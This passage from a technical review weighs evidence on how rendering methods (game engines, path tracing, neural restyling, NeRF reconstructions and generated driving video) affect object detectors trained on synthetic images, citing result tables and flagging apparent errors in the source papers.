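Their detectors found most of the easy cars in KITTI, so they can't have relied on this rule alone. Nobody has measured how much the rule reduced their accuracy on real cars. A developer could test this by pasting labelled cars cut from real photographs into some of the training images and checking whether the detector finds more real cars than it does with the same number of extra rendered cars.

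Some of the marks a game engine leaves on its images can be randomized by varying the renderer itself. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) describes renders at eight quality levels from two pipelines of the Unity game engine, which differ in lights, shadows, edge smoothing and dithering (noise added to hide colour bands). Mixing such levels in one training set would vary marks that a single pipeline holds constant. Carlson and colleagues suggest adding their simulated camera effects to scene randomization, which would also vary blur and noise.

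The developer still has to choose the ranges. Uniformly random settings don't produce uniformly varied images. For example, a lamp with uniformly random power overexposes many of them. Araya-Martinez and colleagues therefore set the light to E = E_max · u^γ, where u rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the dataset. With γ = 2, half of the images get less than a quarter of the maximum light. This gave only a marginal gain on their own parts. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that wider variation doesn't guarantee that the training images cover the conditions a detector will meet, because developers can't anticipate all of them.

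## Light, materials and photorealistic rendering

Domain randomization changes the position and brightness of lamps, but the engine still computes their light in the same simplified way. Changing that computation requires a different renderer, usually a path tracer. Path tracing takes far longer per image, so it is worth using only if it improves detectors' performance on real roads enough to justify the extra time.

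### How engines approximate light

Game engines and path tracers both try to solve the rendering equation, which gives the light L_out leaving a point on a surface:

L_out = L_emit + ∫ f · L_in · cos θ dω

L_emit is light that the surface produces itself, as a headlight does. L_in is the light arriving from one direction, f describes how strongly the surface reflects it towards the camera, and θ is the angle between that direction and the perpendicular to the surface. The integral adds up the reflected light over all directions from which light can arrive. The equation is hard to solve because L_in is the L_out of some other surface. A car door and the road, for example, each get part of their light from the other.

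A path tracer starts at a pixel, follows a line into the scene, continues from each surface in a random direction and adds up the light it meets. Averaging many such paths gives the pixel the right brightness, but averaging only a few leaves the image grainy. The grain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so eight times as many paths reduce it by a factor of 2.8.

A game engine has milliseconds to render each frame. It draws the visible polygons and computes the light that reaches each pixel directly from the sun or a lamp. For shadows, it usually draws the scene again from the lamp's position to check which surfaces are visible from there. It approximates bounced light with shortcuts such as adding a constant glow everywhere or using brightness values computed in advance for buildings that never move. Reflections often come from a picture recorded earlier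 at a nearby spot, or from the current frame, which may not contain what should be reflected. For example, a door that faces the camera should reflect the street behind the camera.

Tsirikoglou, Kronander and colleagues (2017) note in *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation* that computing light in advance is worthwhile only if the developer takes many pictures of the same world, whereas a training set benefits from a new world in every picture.

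### Shadows, colour and paint

The road under a car shows how much a simple glow can miss. On an evenly overcast day, a point on the road lying a distance d inside the edge of a long car with ground clearance h receives, from that side, this share of the light on open road:

share = (1 − d / √(d² + h²)) / 2

Under a car 1.8 metres wide with 20 centimetres of clearance, the road gets 50% as much skylight at the car's edge as it does in the open. This falls to 28% ten centimetres further in and about 4% half a metre in, counting light from both sides. An engine that adds the same ambient light everywhere would draw this strip as bright as the open road, and the car would seem to float.

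Many engines correct for this with ambient occlusion, which darkens a point according to how much nearby geometry blocks the light. *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data* (Schlachter, DeFanti and colleagues, 2019) explains that it works from on-screen geometry, so it can miss an object that isn't visible to the camera.

The dark strip under a car is a valid cue for a detector because real cars have it too. A rendering engine that draws it faintly deprives the detector of useful information rather than creating a shortcut. Simulated lidar that treats windows as solid does the same.

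The nearest evidence on shadows comes from robotics. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* reports that switching on directional light cut a network's error in locating objects by about 68%, and that better shadows reduced the error further. Dithering, which is unrelated to light, also helped, so some of the gain from higher render quality must have other causes. In *GeoSim* (2021), which inserts cars into real street video, adding shadows made the images much more convincing to people but did not improve the Fréchet Inception Distance, an automatic score that compares images by the features a network extracts. We can't tell from either result how a car detector would behave.

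Colour bleed is the tint that a surface casts on nearby surfaces, such as the reddish patch of road beside a red car. If an engine leaves it out, the whole image lacks it, so its absence can't help a detector locate anything. Experiments on bounced light have not separated the effect of the tint from that of the extra brightness.

Car paint is the most likely shortcut of the three. If an engine gives all its cars one simple glossy material and uses it on nothing else, that material identifies cars in the training data but not on real roads. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) tested something close to this. The researchers added rendered cars to real photographs and trained a network to estimate the camera's viewing direction for each car. The error on real photographs fell when they replaced simple paint with a more complex metallic material, and fell again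 when they replaced uniform light with a randomly placed lamp. With the simplest renders, but not the better ones, the error rose once rendered cars dominated the training set.

That would be expected if the network had learned something peculiar to the simple renders, but poor images could produce the same result without any shortcut. The task also supplied correct boxes, so the network never had to tell a car from its background, as a detector must. Paint that occurs only on cars would therefore help a detector more.

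### Path-traced streets

Tsirikoglou and colleagues built a generator that makes a new street for each image, with its own buildings, road surface, traffic, sun and clouds, and renders it by path tracing. They produced 25,000 images and used them to train segmentation networks. Wrenninge and Unger, who both worked on the generator, later used it to make Synscapes, which also has 25,000 images.

The table gives segmentation scores, not detection scores, measured as mean overlap (mIoU) on real Cityscapes photographs. Each pair of columns comes from a separate set of experiments.

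| Training images | DFCN, Tsirikoglou and colleagues | FRRN, Tsirikoglou and colleagues | FRRN, Wrenninge and Unger | DeepLab v3+, Wrenninge and Unger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-traced | 36.93 | 31.15 | 45.20 | 50.35 |
| Grand Theft Auto V, 2016 | 31.12 | 20.42 | 20.88 | 32.20 |
| SYNTHIA | 20.70 | 21.75 | 21.78 | 32.73 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 67.71 | 68.15 | 68.27 | 76.56 |

The path-traced images scored higher than both game-engine sets in every column, even the second, where three of the 19 classes were absent from the path-traced images and counted as zero. All the synthetic images scored far below real photographs.

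The advantage is less clear for the classes that matter to a detector. DFCN, which starts from weights pretrained on photographs, scored 51.0 on cars when trained on the path-traced set and 73.5 when trained on the game. On people, it scored 49.7 and 40.6 respectively. With DeepLab, training on Synscapes rather than the game raised the score by 5.4 points on cars and 7.9 on people, compared with 30.5 on road. The large differences on cars appeared with FRRN. Tsirikoglou and colleagues trained FRRN from scratch, and they suggest that pretrained weights hide part of the gap by supplying features that the game images lack. Developers nearly always start driving detectors from pretrained weights, so the smaller differences are the better guide.

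Wrenninge and Unger trained detectors on Synscapes and tested them on 500 KITTI images. Faster R-CNN scored 0.237 mAP@0.5, compared with 0.716 when trained on KITTI. FastBox scored 53.4 on KITTI's Moderate difficulty level, compared with 89.0. They attribute the low scores to Synscapes being designed to resemble Cityscapes rather than KITTI. They trained no detector on game images, so these results don't show whether path-traced images are better than game images for training detectors.

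Wrenninge and Unger found that a detector trained on KITTI scored 0.400 on Synscapes and 0.115 on the 2017 game images. They credit most of the difference to better sensor simulation and more carefully varied scenes in Synscapes. Label errors in the game images may also explain some of it. Ljungqvist and colleagues' detector, trained on real images, did as well in the game as on real roads, but only after they had cleaned the game's labels, and Wrenninge and Unger mention no such cleaning.

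Besides different lighting, Synscapes has finer geometry, better materials, a simulated lens and sensor, and a different scene in every image. Its layout also resembles the Cityscapes photographs used for the segmentation tests. Both papers leave measuring the separate effect of light to future work.

### Better light on the same scene

Several experiments hold the scene fixed. Schlachter and colleagues scanned 25 toys from an older photographic dataset and rendered each in the same position as in the photographs. They trained a small classifier on each version and tested it on real photographs, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

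| Light in the training images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, only surface colour | 53.3% |
| Smooth shading without shadows | 53.1% |
| Smooth shading with ambient occlusion | 60.9% |
| Direct light with hard shadows | 66.5% |
| Full bounced light, 1 path per pixel | 64.4% |
| Full bounced light, 4 paths per pixel | 73.1% |
| Full bounced light, 128 paths per pixel | 74.7% |
| Real photographs | 95.0% |

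Shading had no effect until shadows were added. Bounced light then added up to eight points, but the direct-light version also used a different lamp, so not all of that gain comes from the bounces. Increasing the number of paths from 4 to 128 added 1.6 points. Even the best render scored 20 points below photographs of the same toys. Those photographs are black and white, which rules out any benefit from colour bleed.

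Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence for detection in *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection*. They dropped household objects and warehouse products into detailed 3D rooms, let simulated physics settle them, and path-traced the scenes at several quality levels. For comparison, they drew the same objects in the same poses with a simple renderer and put them on random photographs. They trained Faster R-CNN, pretrained on COCO, with two backbones and measured mAP@0.75 on real images.

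| Training images | Household, Inception-ResNet | Household, ResNet-101 | Warehouse, Inception-ResNet | Warehouse, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-traced, high quality | 55.9 | 49.9 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| Path-traced, low quality | 49.8 | 44.6 | 72.9 | 65.1 |
| Path-traced, high quality, wrong room | – | – | 58.7 | 51.6 |
| Simple render on random photographs | 44.7 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 52.7 |

Much of the largest gain, from 48.0 to 71.9, depends on the room. When the warehouse products lay in a room unlike the warehouse, the gain shrank to 10.7 points with one backbone and vanished with the other. The composites also had pasted borders and cast no shadows on their surroundings, so the comparison involves much more than light.

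The high-quality and low-quality rows give a better-controlled comparison, because only the rendering settings differ. Higher quality added 6.1 and 5.3 points for household objects. For warehouse products, it lowered the score by one point with one backbone and raised it by 3.3 with the other. Hodaň and colleagues explain that the warehouse scene has matte surfaces and no daylight, so even a quick render of it is fairly clean. A street has sun, glass and glossy paint, so it is probably more like the household scenes.

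One such test has used street scenes, for segmentation. In *Model-driven Simulations for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Veeravasarapu, Rothkopf and Ramesh (2016) generated 5,000 street scenes and rendered each at seven levels, from plain matte shading to path tracing with 130 samples per pixel. They left glassy reflections out of the path-traced versions because the reflections apparently lowered the score on Cityscapes. This is odd, since reflections are physically correct. It is possibly because the scenes used 3D models from online collections, whose materials may not have been good enough for accurate reflections.

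The kind of light can matter as much as its accuracy. In *A study of the effect of the illumination model*, Zhang, Jia and Ivrissimtzis (2020) trained networks to find small bumps on 3D-printed objects, using images rendered under eight lighting models, some recorded in real places and some built by hand. The choice of lighting model affected the results about as much as the choice of network. Lighting similar to that in the room where they took the test photographs worked better, whether it was recorded or modelled.

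### The 2026 study of indirect light

*The Power of Light* (2026), a study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, examines bounced light. It uses parts and tools from a truck-assembly line in a demonstration factory, such as cabins, chassis and a glue gun, rather than driving scenes. The researchers trained COCO-pretrained YOLOv12 models on about 4,600 synthetic images per setup, without any augmentation. They tested the models on 167 labelled real photographs and another 140 that contained no target object.

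The researchers path-traced every image, including those for the baseline, and always kept bounced light on in the renderer. They changed what the light could bounce off by placing the objects first in an empty black space, then above a white floor, and finally inside a full model of the factory. One camera pointed down from near the ceiling lamps and another pointed from the side, at dim, medium and bright settings.

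The table shows how many points each addition changed the score, in mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Addition | Camera | Does the visible background change? | Dim | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Side | No | +5.1 | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Factory | Ceiling | No | 0.0 | +0.7 | −5.3 |
| Floor | Ceiling | Yes | +18.3 | +19.4 | +19.6 |
| Factory | Side | Yes | 0.0 | +8.7 | +15.6 |

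When the background stayed the same, the extra bounced light made little difference, and in bright scenes it made results worse. The large gains came when the camera could also see the new surroundings. The floor is the clearest example. At the same two light settings, it added about 19 points when the camera could see it and changed the score by between −1.0 and +1.7 points when the camera could not. The researchers acknowledge that their best result, 75.8 with the side camera in the bright factory, can't be attributed to light or background alone.

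The dim column is unreliable. It reports a score of 60.9 for the side camera above the white floor, but the eight class scores average 66.8. The dim factory has the same total and several identical class scores, which looks like a copying error. The study's main evidence for a single bounce of light, a gain of 5.1 points, depends on the 60.9 figure.

Highlights from bright lamps directly above the ceiling camera washed out the surface detail of the parts, and in the black space the score fell to 35.7, compared with 61.2 for the side camera. A low sun behind the camera could cause a similar problem in a driving dataset, though the study didn't test outdoor light.

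### Current engines and driving

Newer engines compute some bounced light in real time, as Lumen does in Unreal Engine 5. *SV2V-RSim* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Lumen to build a driving dataset and compared it with OPV2V, an older CARLA-based set, after cutting the new training data down to the same size. On real data, one detector scored 8.6 mAP@0.5 for cars after training on OPV2V and 27.2 after training on the new dataset. Another detector's score rose from 23.4 to 34.3. Training on real data gave 51.1 and 53.6.

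These detectors used lidar, however, and a lidar simulator doesn't use the engine's sunlight or reflections. The gains must come from something else, such as better vehicle models, more varied maps or different traffic. For camera images, *SV2V-RSim* reports only automatic image-quality scores, one of which rose by 7%.

*RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than earlier synthetic datasets and has labels for up to 64 classes. But its streets, vehicles and labels differ from theirs as well as its renderer, so the improvement can't be attributed to rendering alone. *NeuralSRender* (2026) kept the content fixed by using a neural network to redraw CARLA scenes. YOLOv8 scored 35.1 AP@0.5 on real street photographs after training on the raw frames and 40.6 after training on the redrawn ones. This comparison tests a learned renderer, not more physically accurate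 rendering.

A developer could run the missing experiment with few resources by rendering the same CARLA streets with Lumen on, with Lumen off, and by path tracing, then training the same camera detector several times on each version.

### Realism against variety

Wrenninge and Unger make the broadest case for realism. Synscapes outperformed the game-engine datasets both as training data and as a test set for networks trained on real photographs, and they see no sign that networks learn on their own to ignore the difference between rendered and real images. Tsirikoglou and colleagues add that the components of realism multiply, so a car looks real only if both its model and the light are good. If so, a test that improves only the light may show little effect because something else in the scene is still poor.

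The usual reply is that variety explains much of the same evidence. Tsirikoglou and colleagues themselves credit the uniqueness of each image, and their dataset did worse than the game's on buildings and vegetation, where the game has more variety. Structured domain randomization outperformed better-looking images from Grand Theft Auto V. In the factory-parts experiment of Araya-Martinez and colleagues, random materials did better than carefully matched ones, even though a path tracer rendered both. When Schlachter and colleagues used a neural network to alter their renders, the versions that trained the best classifiers had exaggerated edges and shadows and no longer looked realistic.

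Hodaň and colleagues needed 12 minutes of processor time to render a high-quality image and 15 seconds for a low-quality one, so 48 low-quality images take as long to render as one high-quality image. They trained on equal numbers of both. It is an open question whether the high-quality images would keep their advantage of 3 to 6 points if both sets were given the same total rendering time. The answer depends partly on whether the developer has 48 different scenes to render.

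For training, the evidence favours getting shadows and plausible surroundings right first and using the rest of the budget for variety. Realism matters more in simulated tests, as Tsirikoglou and colleagues note, because neither pretrained weights nor later training on real images can make up for an unrealistic test image. Wrenninge and Unger used Synscapes to find the conditions in which a network trained on Cityscapes performs poorly, and a low sun was among the worst. Such findings depend on how accurately the light is simulated. At the Eindhoven intersection, simulated darkness hurt the detector far more than real darkness did.

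## Learned renderers and image translation

A path tracer simulates the physics of light, but an artist still has to model every surface. A learned renderer learns how streets look from photographs or video, including grime and haze that nobody has modelled. It also produces artifacts that no game engine does, and a detector can learn those too.

Driving researchers use three kinds of learned renderer. The first restyles frames from a simulator, the second rebuilds a recorded street as a 3D scene and renders it again, and the third generates new video from a layout of cars and lanes.

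### Restyling rendered frames

The most direct method is to feed the finished render to an image model. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) does this to CARLA frames with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. The model can add snow, which CARLA lacks, and it draws wet roads more convincingly than CARLA does. The researchers then blend its output with the original frame.

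*NeuralSRender* starts from G-buffers, the images in which an engine stores each pixel's base colour, depth, surface direction, roughness and metallic quality. An encoder compresses the five G-buffer videos, a small added layer merges them with a noisy video, and a pretrained video diffusion model removes the noise. A text prompt sets the weather and time of day. Cars should stay where CARLA placed them, so the developer can reuse CARLA's bounding boxes.

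Real driving videos come without G-buffers, so the researchers had to estimate them with another network, which makes errors. They therefore trained the merging layer on synthetic video with exact buffers, froze it, and then adapted the model to real video.

Restyling replaces the engine's simplified lighting and much of its plastic look, but keeps its 3D models and traffic. The base colour also comes from the engine's textures, so a crack that repeats along CARLA's road may still repeat in the restyled version.

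The researchers trained YOLOv8 and a segmentation network on several versions of the same CARLA scenes and tested them on real photographs. The last column shows how much the restyling changed the scene's estimated depth.

| Training frames | Detection, AP@0.5 | Segmentation, mIoU | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CARLA | 35.1 | 32.4 | – |
| Restyled from depth only | 30.9 | 37.4 | 0.060 |
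| Restyled from edges only | 37.4 | 35.2 | 0.040 |
| Restyled from base colour only | 38.1 | 37.6 | 0.041 |
| Restyled from all five buffers | 40.6 | 40.8 | 0.032 |

Restyling from depth alone raised the segmentation score by 5 points and lowered the detection score by 4.2. Detection probably got worse because objects no longer matched their boxes, since this version also changed the geometry most. Segmentation scores depend heavily on large surfaces such as road and sky, where a few misplaced pixels hardly matter. Distant cars are much more sensitive to such shifts. If a restyled car sits 4 pixels to the side of its box, their intersection over union is 0.92 for a car 100 pixels wide but only 0.67 for a car 20 pixels wide.

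Some errors are worse than a small shift. A version of the model trained in a single stage drew the rear of a car as its front, which leaves the 2D box correct but would make the heading in a 3D label wrong. Cosmos Transfer 2.5, guided by edges from the render, added lens flares and objects that weren't in the scene, partly because the edges included shadow outlines. An added car has no box, so the detector learns to treat it as background.

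The researchers don't report a score for a YOLOv8 trained on real photographs from the same dataset, so we can't tell what share of the gap the 5.5-point gain closes.

### What restyling costs by itself

A developer can measure the damage from restyling by applying it to real photographs. *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues, 2025) does this while comparing a diffusion model with the Unity game engine on images of construction sites with workers, cranes and excavators. It uses 3,000 real photographs, 3,000 Unity renders with randomized light, materials and layout, and 3,000 restyled photographs, which the diffusion model generated from the edges of the real ones. The restyled photographs kept the original bounding boxes.

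They trained YOLO11n, a very small detector, for 20 passes through each mixture and tested it on 300 other real photographs. The table gives mAP@0.5.

| Share of real photographs replaced | By Unity renders | By restyled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 10% | 62.7 | 57.9 |
| 25% | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 49.4 |
| All | 4.5 | 38.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop for Unity alone as 50%, but the score fell by 50 points, which is a 92% drop. The detector trained on restyled photographs lost 16.5 points, or 30%.

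The comparison between the two ways of making images is uneven, because the restyled photographs kept the layout of real construction sites, whereas the Unity scenes differed from those sites in content as well as appearance. The 16.5-point drop is more informative because the photographs and boxes were the same and only the restyling changed. It combines the effects of the generator's look, missing detail and objects that drifted away from their boxes.

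Benkedadra and colleagues suggest that the Unity detector overfitted to regularities such as unrealistically sharp edges. That would be a shortcut, but they didn't test this explanation by varying the edges.

The results with small shares of Unity renders are hard to interpret. Replacing 10% of the photographs with renders raised the score by almost 8 points, but replacing 25% lowered it by 14. The test set is small, and the scores for 75% and 90% Unity are the same to four digits, which looks like a copying error. The collapse in score with Unity renders alone is far too large to be chance.

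### Rebuilding a recorded drive

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives a colour and an opacity for any point in a scene. To draw a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

pixel = Σ cᵢ · aᵢ · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point and aᵢ is its opacity. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the recorded frames. Gaussian splatting uses the same blending but stores the scene as very many soft, semi-transparent blobs, which are faster to draw. Methods for driving usually store each moving vehicle as a separate object that travels along its recorded path.

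Reconstructions take everything from the recording, so they have no artist-made textures, crude car meshes or engine lighting. Their typical fault is the floater, a fragment of colour that hangs in the air. For example, if a ray passes through haze with opacity 0.3 and brightness 100 and then hits a car with brightness 40, the pixel's brightness is 0.3 · 100 + 0.7 · 40 = 58. A solid car with brightness 58 and no haze gives the same pixel, so this frame alone can't distinguish the two. A view from elsewhere could, but on a straight road a car's camera records most of the street from a single path. If the virtual camera then moves one lane over, the haze no longer lines up with the car and appears as a grey smudge.

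The faults get worse as the new viewpoint moves away from the recorded ones. In *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an intersection from roadside cameras and lidar and rendered it from the viewpoint of a passing car. Some of the six Gaussian-splatting methods they tried produced broken-up roads or vehicles that merged with the background. A merged vehicle still has its correct bounding box from the recording, but no visible edge where the box ends.

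A reconstruction stores the light of the original drive, so a car inserted into it later may be lit differently from its surroundings, as *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* points out.

### Detectors trained on real images and tested on reconstructions

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how much these faults disturb a detector. They reconstructed drives from the real dataset nuScenes with NeuRAD, at the time the best such method for driving data. They held some frames out of the reconstruction, rendered the same views, and ran detectors on both the photographs and the renders. The objects and labels were identical, so any difference in the detections came from the rendering.

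The test used 111 validation scenes, all in daytime and without heavy rain, because no neural renderer could handle lens flare or water spray. NeuRAD also treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

The three detectors predict 3D bounding boxes from camera images. FCOS3D processes one image at a time, while PETR and BEVFormer combine images from several cameras. All three had been trained on real images, and Lindström's team then fine-tuned them in three ways. The first added noise, blur, colour changes and lower resolution to the training photographs. The second replaced some training photographs with NeuRAD renders of the same view. The third used an image translator in the unusual direction, adding NeRF-like faults to real photographs, which requires far fewer resources than reconstructing more drives. The scores are mAP.

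| Fine-tuning | FCOS3D, real | FCOS3D, rendered | PETR, real | PETR, rendered | BEVFormer, real | BEVFormer, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 32.2 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 29.1 |
| Noise, blur and similar | 32.5 | 13.5 | 34.0 | 20.4 | 38.9 | 31.0 |
| NeuRAD renders | 31.2 | 23.5 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| Imitated NeRF faults | 32.5 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 33.0 |

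Without adaptation, the detectors lost 58%, 48% and 24% of their score on the renders. The drop came mainly from missed objects and false alarms, and the boxes the detectors got right were less affected. Ordinary augmentation helped BEVFormer a little and barely helped the other two. Training on renders or on imitated faults worked far better, and FCOS3D gained 10 or 11 points.

Lindström and colleagues conclude that this training reduces accuracy on real images little or not at all. That is true of FCOS3D and BEVFormer, which lost at most one point, but PETR lost 3.5 points with the renders and 7.2 with the imitated faults, losses a developer would notice. The largest gain on real images was half a point, for BEVFormer with ordinary augmentation.

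A detector can score equally well on photographs and renders while making different mistakes, so the team also checked whether it found the same objects in both. They scored the detections on the photographs using the detections on the renders as ground truth, then did the reverse, and averaged the two scores. After training on imitated faults, agreement rose from 77 to 81 out of 100 for BEVFormer and from 46 to 57 for FCOS3D.

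A simulator is only useful if the virtual car can leave the recorded path. When the virtual car was moved 2 metres sideways, BEVFormer's score on renders fell from 32.3 to 26.9 and FCOS3D's from 23.3 to 16.5, even after the third kind of fine-tuning. No photographs exist from those positions, so part of the drop may reflect harder or less familiar views. Among the automatic image scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance and LPIPS best predicted agreement, and both rely on a network's features.

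All these figures come from detectors trained on real images and tested on rendered ones, the reverse of most results in the earlier sections. The drop therefore shows how far to trust a simulated test, but not how a detector trained on reconstructions would perform on real roads. The gap can differ greatly between the two directions, as it did between Ljungqvist and colleagues' game images and real ones.

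### Generating a street from a layout

The third kind of learned renderer needs no 3D scene. The developer supplies a road map, a set of 3D boxes and often a text description, and a diffusion model turns noise into video that should match them. The boxes then serve as labels. Because the model learned from real driving video, its output has none of the engine's textures, meshes or lighting approximations.

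However, the model may not draw a car in every box. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, counted such failures when they used image-editing models to insert objects into street scenes. When a vision-language model planned all the edits in advance, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions (about 9%) changed no pixels in the target area but still passed as successful, each leaving an empty box. They therefore show the planning model the result of each edit, so that it can retry a failed insertion on the other side of the road or with another kind of object. A drawn object can also differ in size and position from the plan, so a second model finds its actual outline and the program fits the 3D box to that.

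Many image generators also leave faint marks because they finish with a decoder that turns a compressed code into pixels. The marks cover the whole image even if the model repainted only one region. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that existing programs for spotting generated images rely on these marks and fail to find the repainted region. Networks evidently learn the marks easily, so a car detector could use them as a shortcut if a developer pasted generated cars into untouched photographs, because only the cars would have them.

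There is some reason to worry that detectors use artifacts in generated images as shortcuts. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects named in a text prompt, on street photographs partly repainted with new objects. The detector seemed to find these objects rather easily. To check whether it was responding to the objects themselves, the study also inserted patches of noise. If a detector draws a box around plain noise, it is probably responding to the patch's sharp edge. The same control would be easy to run on a driving dataset.

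### Generated video as a test for real-trained detectors

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) ran a detector trained on real nuScenes data on video from six driving generators. As with the reconstructions, the synthetic images are test data. The table lists mAP, the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). NDS is half mAP and half a score for errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes. A lower FVD means the video's features, as computed by a network, are closer to those of real footage.

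| Generator | FVD | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 58 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| OpenDWM | 90 | 9.4 | 22.0 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127 | 19.6 | 30.9 |
| X-Scene | 180 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| DreamForge | 190 | 16.4 | 26.7 |
| MagicDrive | 222 | 11.8 | 22.4 |
| Real video | – | 36.6 | 44.7 |

The original table lists OpenDWM's mAP as 0.944, which would be nearly perfect detection. Its NDS and five error scores together imply an mAP of 0.0944, so the decimal point must be misplaced.

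The detector lost 39% of its mAP even with the best generator. OpenDWM has the second most realistic video by FVD but the worst detection score, so a developer can't choose a generator by FVD alone. Liang's team suggest that OpenDWM fits nuScenes less well because it learned from several datasets at once. If so, part of its loss comes from differences between real datasets. DiST-4D and DriveDreamer-2, the two generators with the highest NDS, had the advantage of starting from real frames.

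Liang and colleagues also reconstructed 3D scenes from the generated videos with Gaussian splatting. The reconstructions from MagicDrive and DreamForge videos were dense clouds of floaters, because the frames weren't consistent with a single 3D scene. For each of the six generators, human raters gave the vehicles an average realism score between 2.0 and 2.8 out of 10.

### Generated video as training data

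These results are weak evidence of how generated images affect training, since a detector may learn something from imperfect images. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* found that earlier papers had overstated the benefit of training on generated data. They had typically trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with one trained only on real data for half as long. When trained for equally long, the real-only detector scored 38.4 mAP, while detectors that also used generated data from five earlier methods scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

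The researchers blame the practice of regenerating streets from their original layouts, which adds no new situations. Their method, Dream4Drive, places 3D models of vehicles and other objects into recorded scenes and uses a video model to redraw the result with matching shadows and reflections. They added 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones. For comparison, they also pasted the same 3D models into the scenes without the redrawing step. The scores are mAP on real images.

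| Training length | Real images only | With pasted objects | With redrawn objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

At the standard training length, crude pasting brought almost all of the gain, so adding objects mattered much more than how they looked. Redrawing them with the learned renderer added 0.6 to 1.4 points. With longer training, the benefit of pasting vanished and that of redrawing shrank to 1.4 points. At the two longer training lengths, detectors trained on pasted objects estimated headings slightly better than those trained on redrawn ones, probably because a pasted model fits its box exactly and a redrawn one may not.

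Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in November 2026. Regenerating the whole nuScenes training set from its own layouts raised mAP from 39.8 to 41.9 but lowered the score for bicycles. Inserting the kinds of objects the detector missed raised mAP to 46.0 with about half as many generated frames.

Both gains are probably too high. Every detector trained for 24 passes over its training set, but generated frames make each pass longer, so the detector with the regenerated set presumably saw almost twice as many images as the real-only one. The team also used the same validation scenes to choose which weak spots to fix and to report the final scores. They never edited those scenes, but a fair estimate would need a third set of roads that had no influence on what they generated.

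Zhang and colleagues' roadside project takes its new content from real traffic. They reconstruct an intersection and use a video model to fill the holes, which yields the view from cars that had no cameras. Adding one generated frame for every two real ones raised the mAP of three detectors by 3.3 to 3.4 points on real images, while adding one for every real frame raised it by 1.3 to 3.1 points. All the data came from a single intersection, so the detectors may have learned that place better without becoming better at finding cars elsewhere.

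## Adding real data

The remedies in the earlier sections change the synthetic images. A developer can also pretrain the backbone on real images, mix real images with synthetic ones during training (co-training), or fine-tune on real images afterward. Most of the detectors described so far already benefited from pretraining on photographs, because they started from weights learned on ImageNet or COCO.

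### Whether to freeze the pretrained layers

Training on rendered images may damage the features that a backbone learned from photographs. Freezing the backbone protects those features but also stops it from learning new ones. Three teams compared frozen and trainable backbones in detectors that, after pretraining, learned only from synthetic images, and got three different results. The scores below are out of 100 and come from tests on real images.

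| Detector | Real test images | Backbone frozen | Backbone trained | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | Small objects, PointGrey camera | 72.5 | 37.4 | Lepetit and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Small objects, PointGrey camera | 68.7 | 24.3 | Lepetit and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet | Small objects, Asus camera | 61.7 | 0.0 | Lepetit and colleagues |
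| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Small objects, Asus camera | 17.1 | 0.0 | Lepetit and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI cars | 66.4 | 78.1 | Tremblay and colleagues |
| R-FCN | KITTI cars | 69.4 | 71.5 | Tremblay and colleagues |
| YOLOv3 | BDD100K, five classes | 12 | 12 | Ljungqvist and colleagues |

The teams used different overlap thresholds, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

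To find the cause of their large gains, Lepetit and colleagues compared the backbone's features for photographs and renderings. They made 1,000 pairs of images, each with a photograph of an object and a copy with a rendering of the object laid over it in the same pose. The frozen backbone produced nearly the same features for both images. After training on synthetic images, the features were much further apart. This suggests that the backbone had learned to respond to some difference between renderings and photographs. But they measured plain Euclidean distance, which also grows if a trained backbone responds more strongly to everything.

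The team's images also contained an obvious shortcut. Each rendered object sat in a photograph taken with the same camera as the test images, so a trainable backbone could learn to find objects by their lack of that camera's noise and processing. The detector would then treat real objects as background. That would explain the scores of zero, but nobody has tested this explanation.

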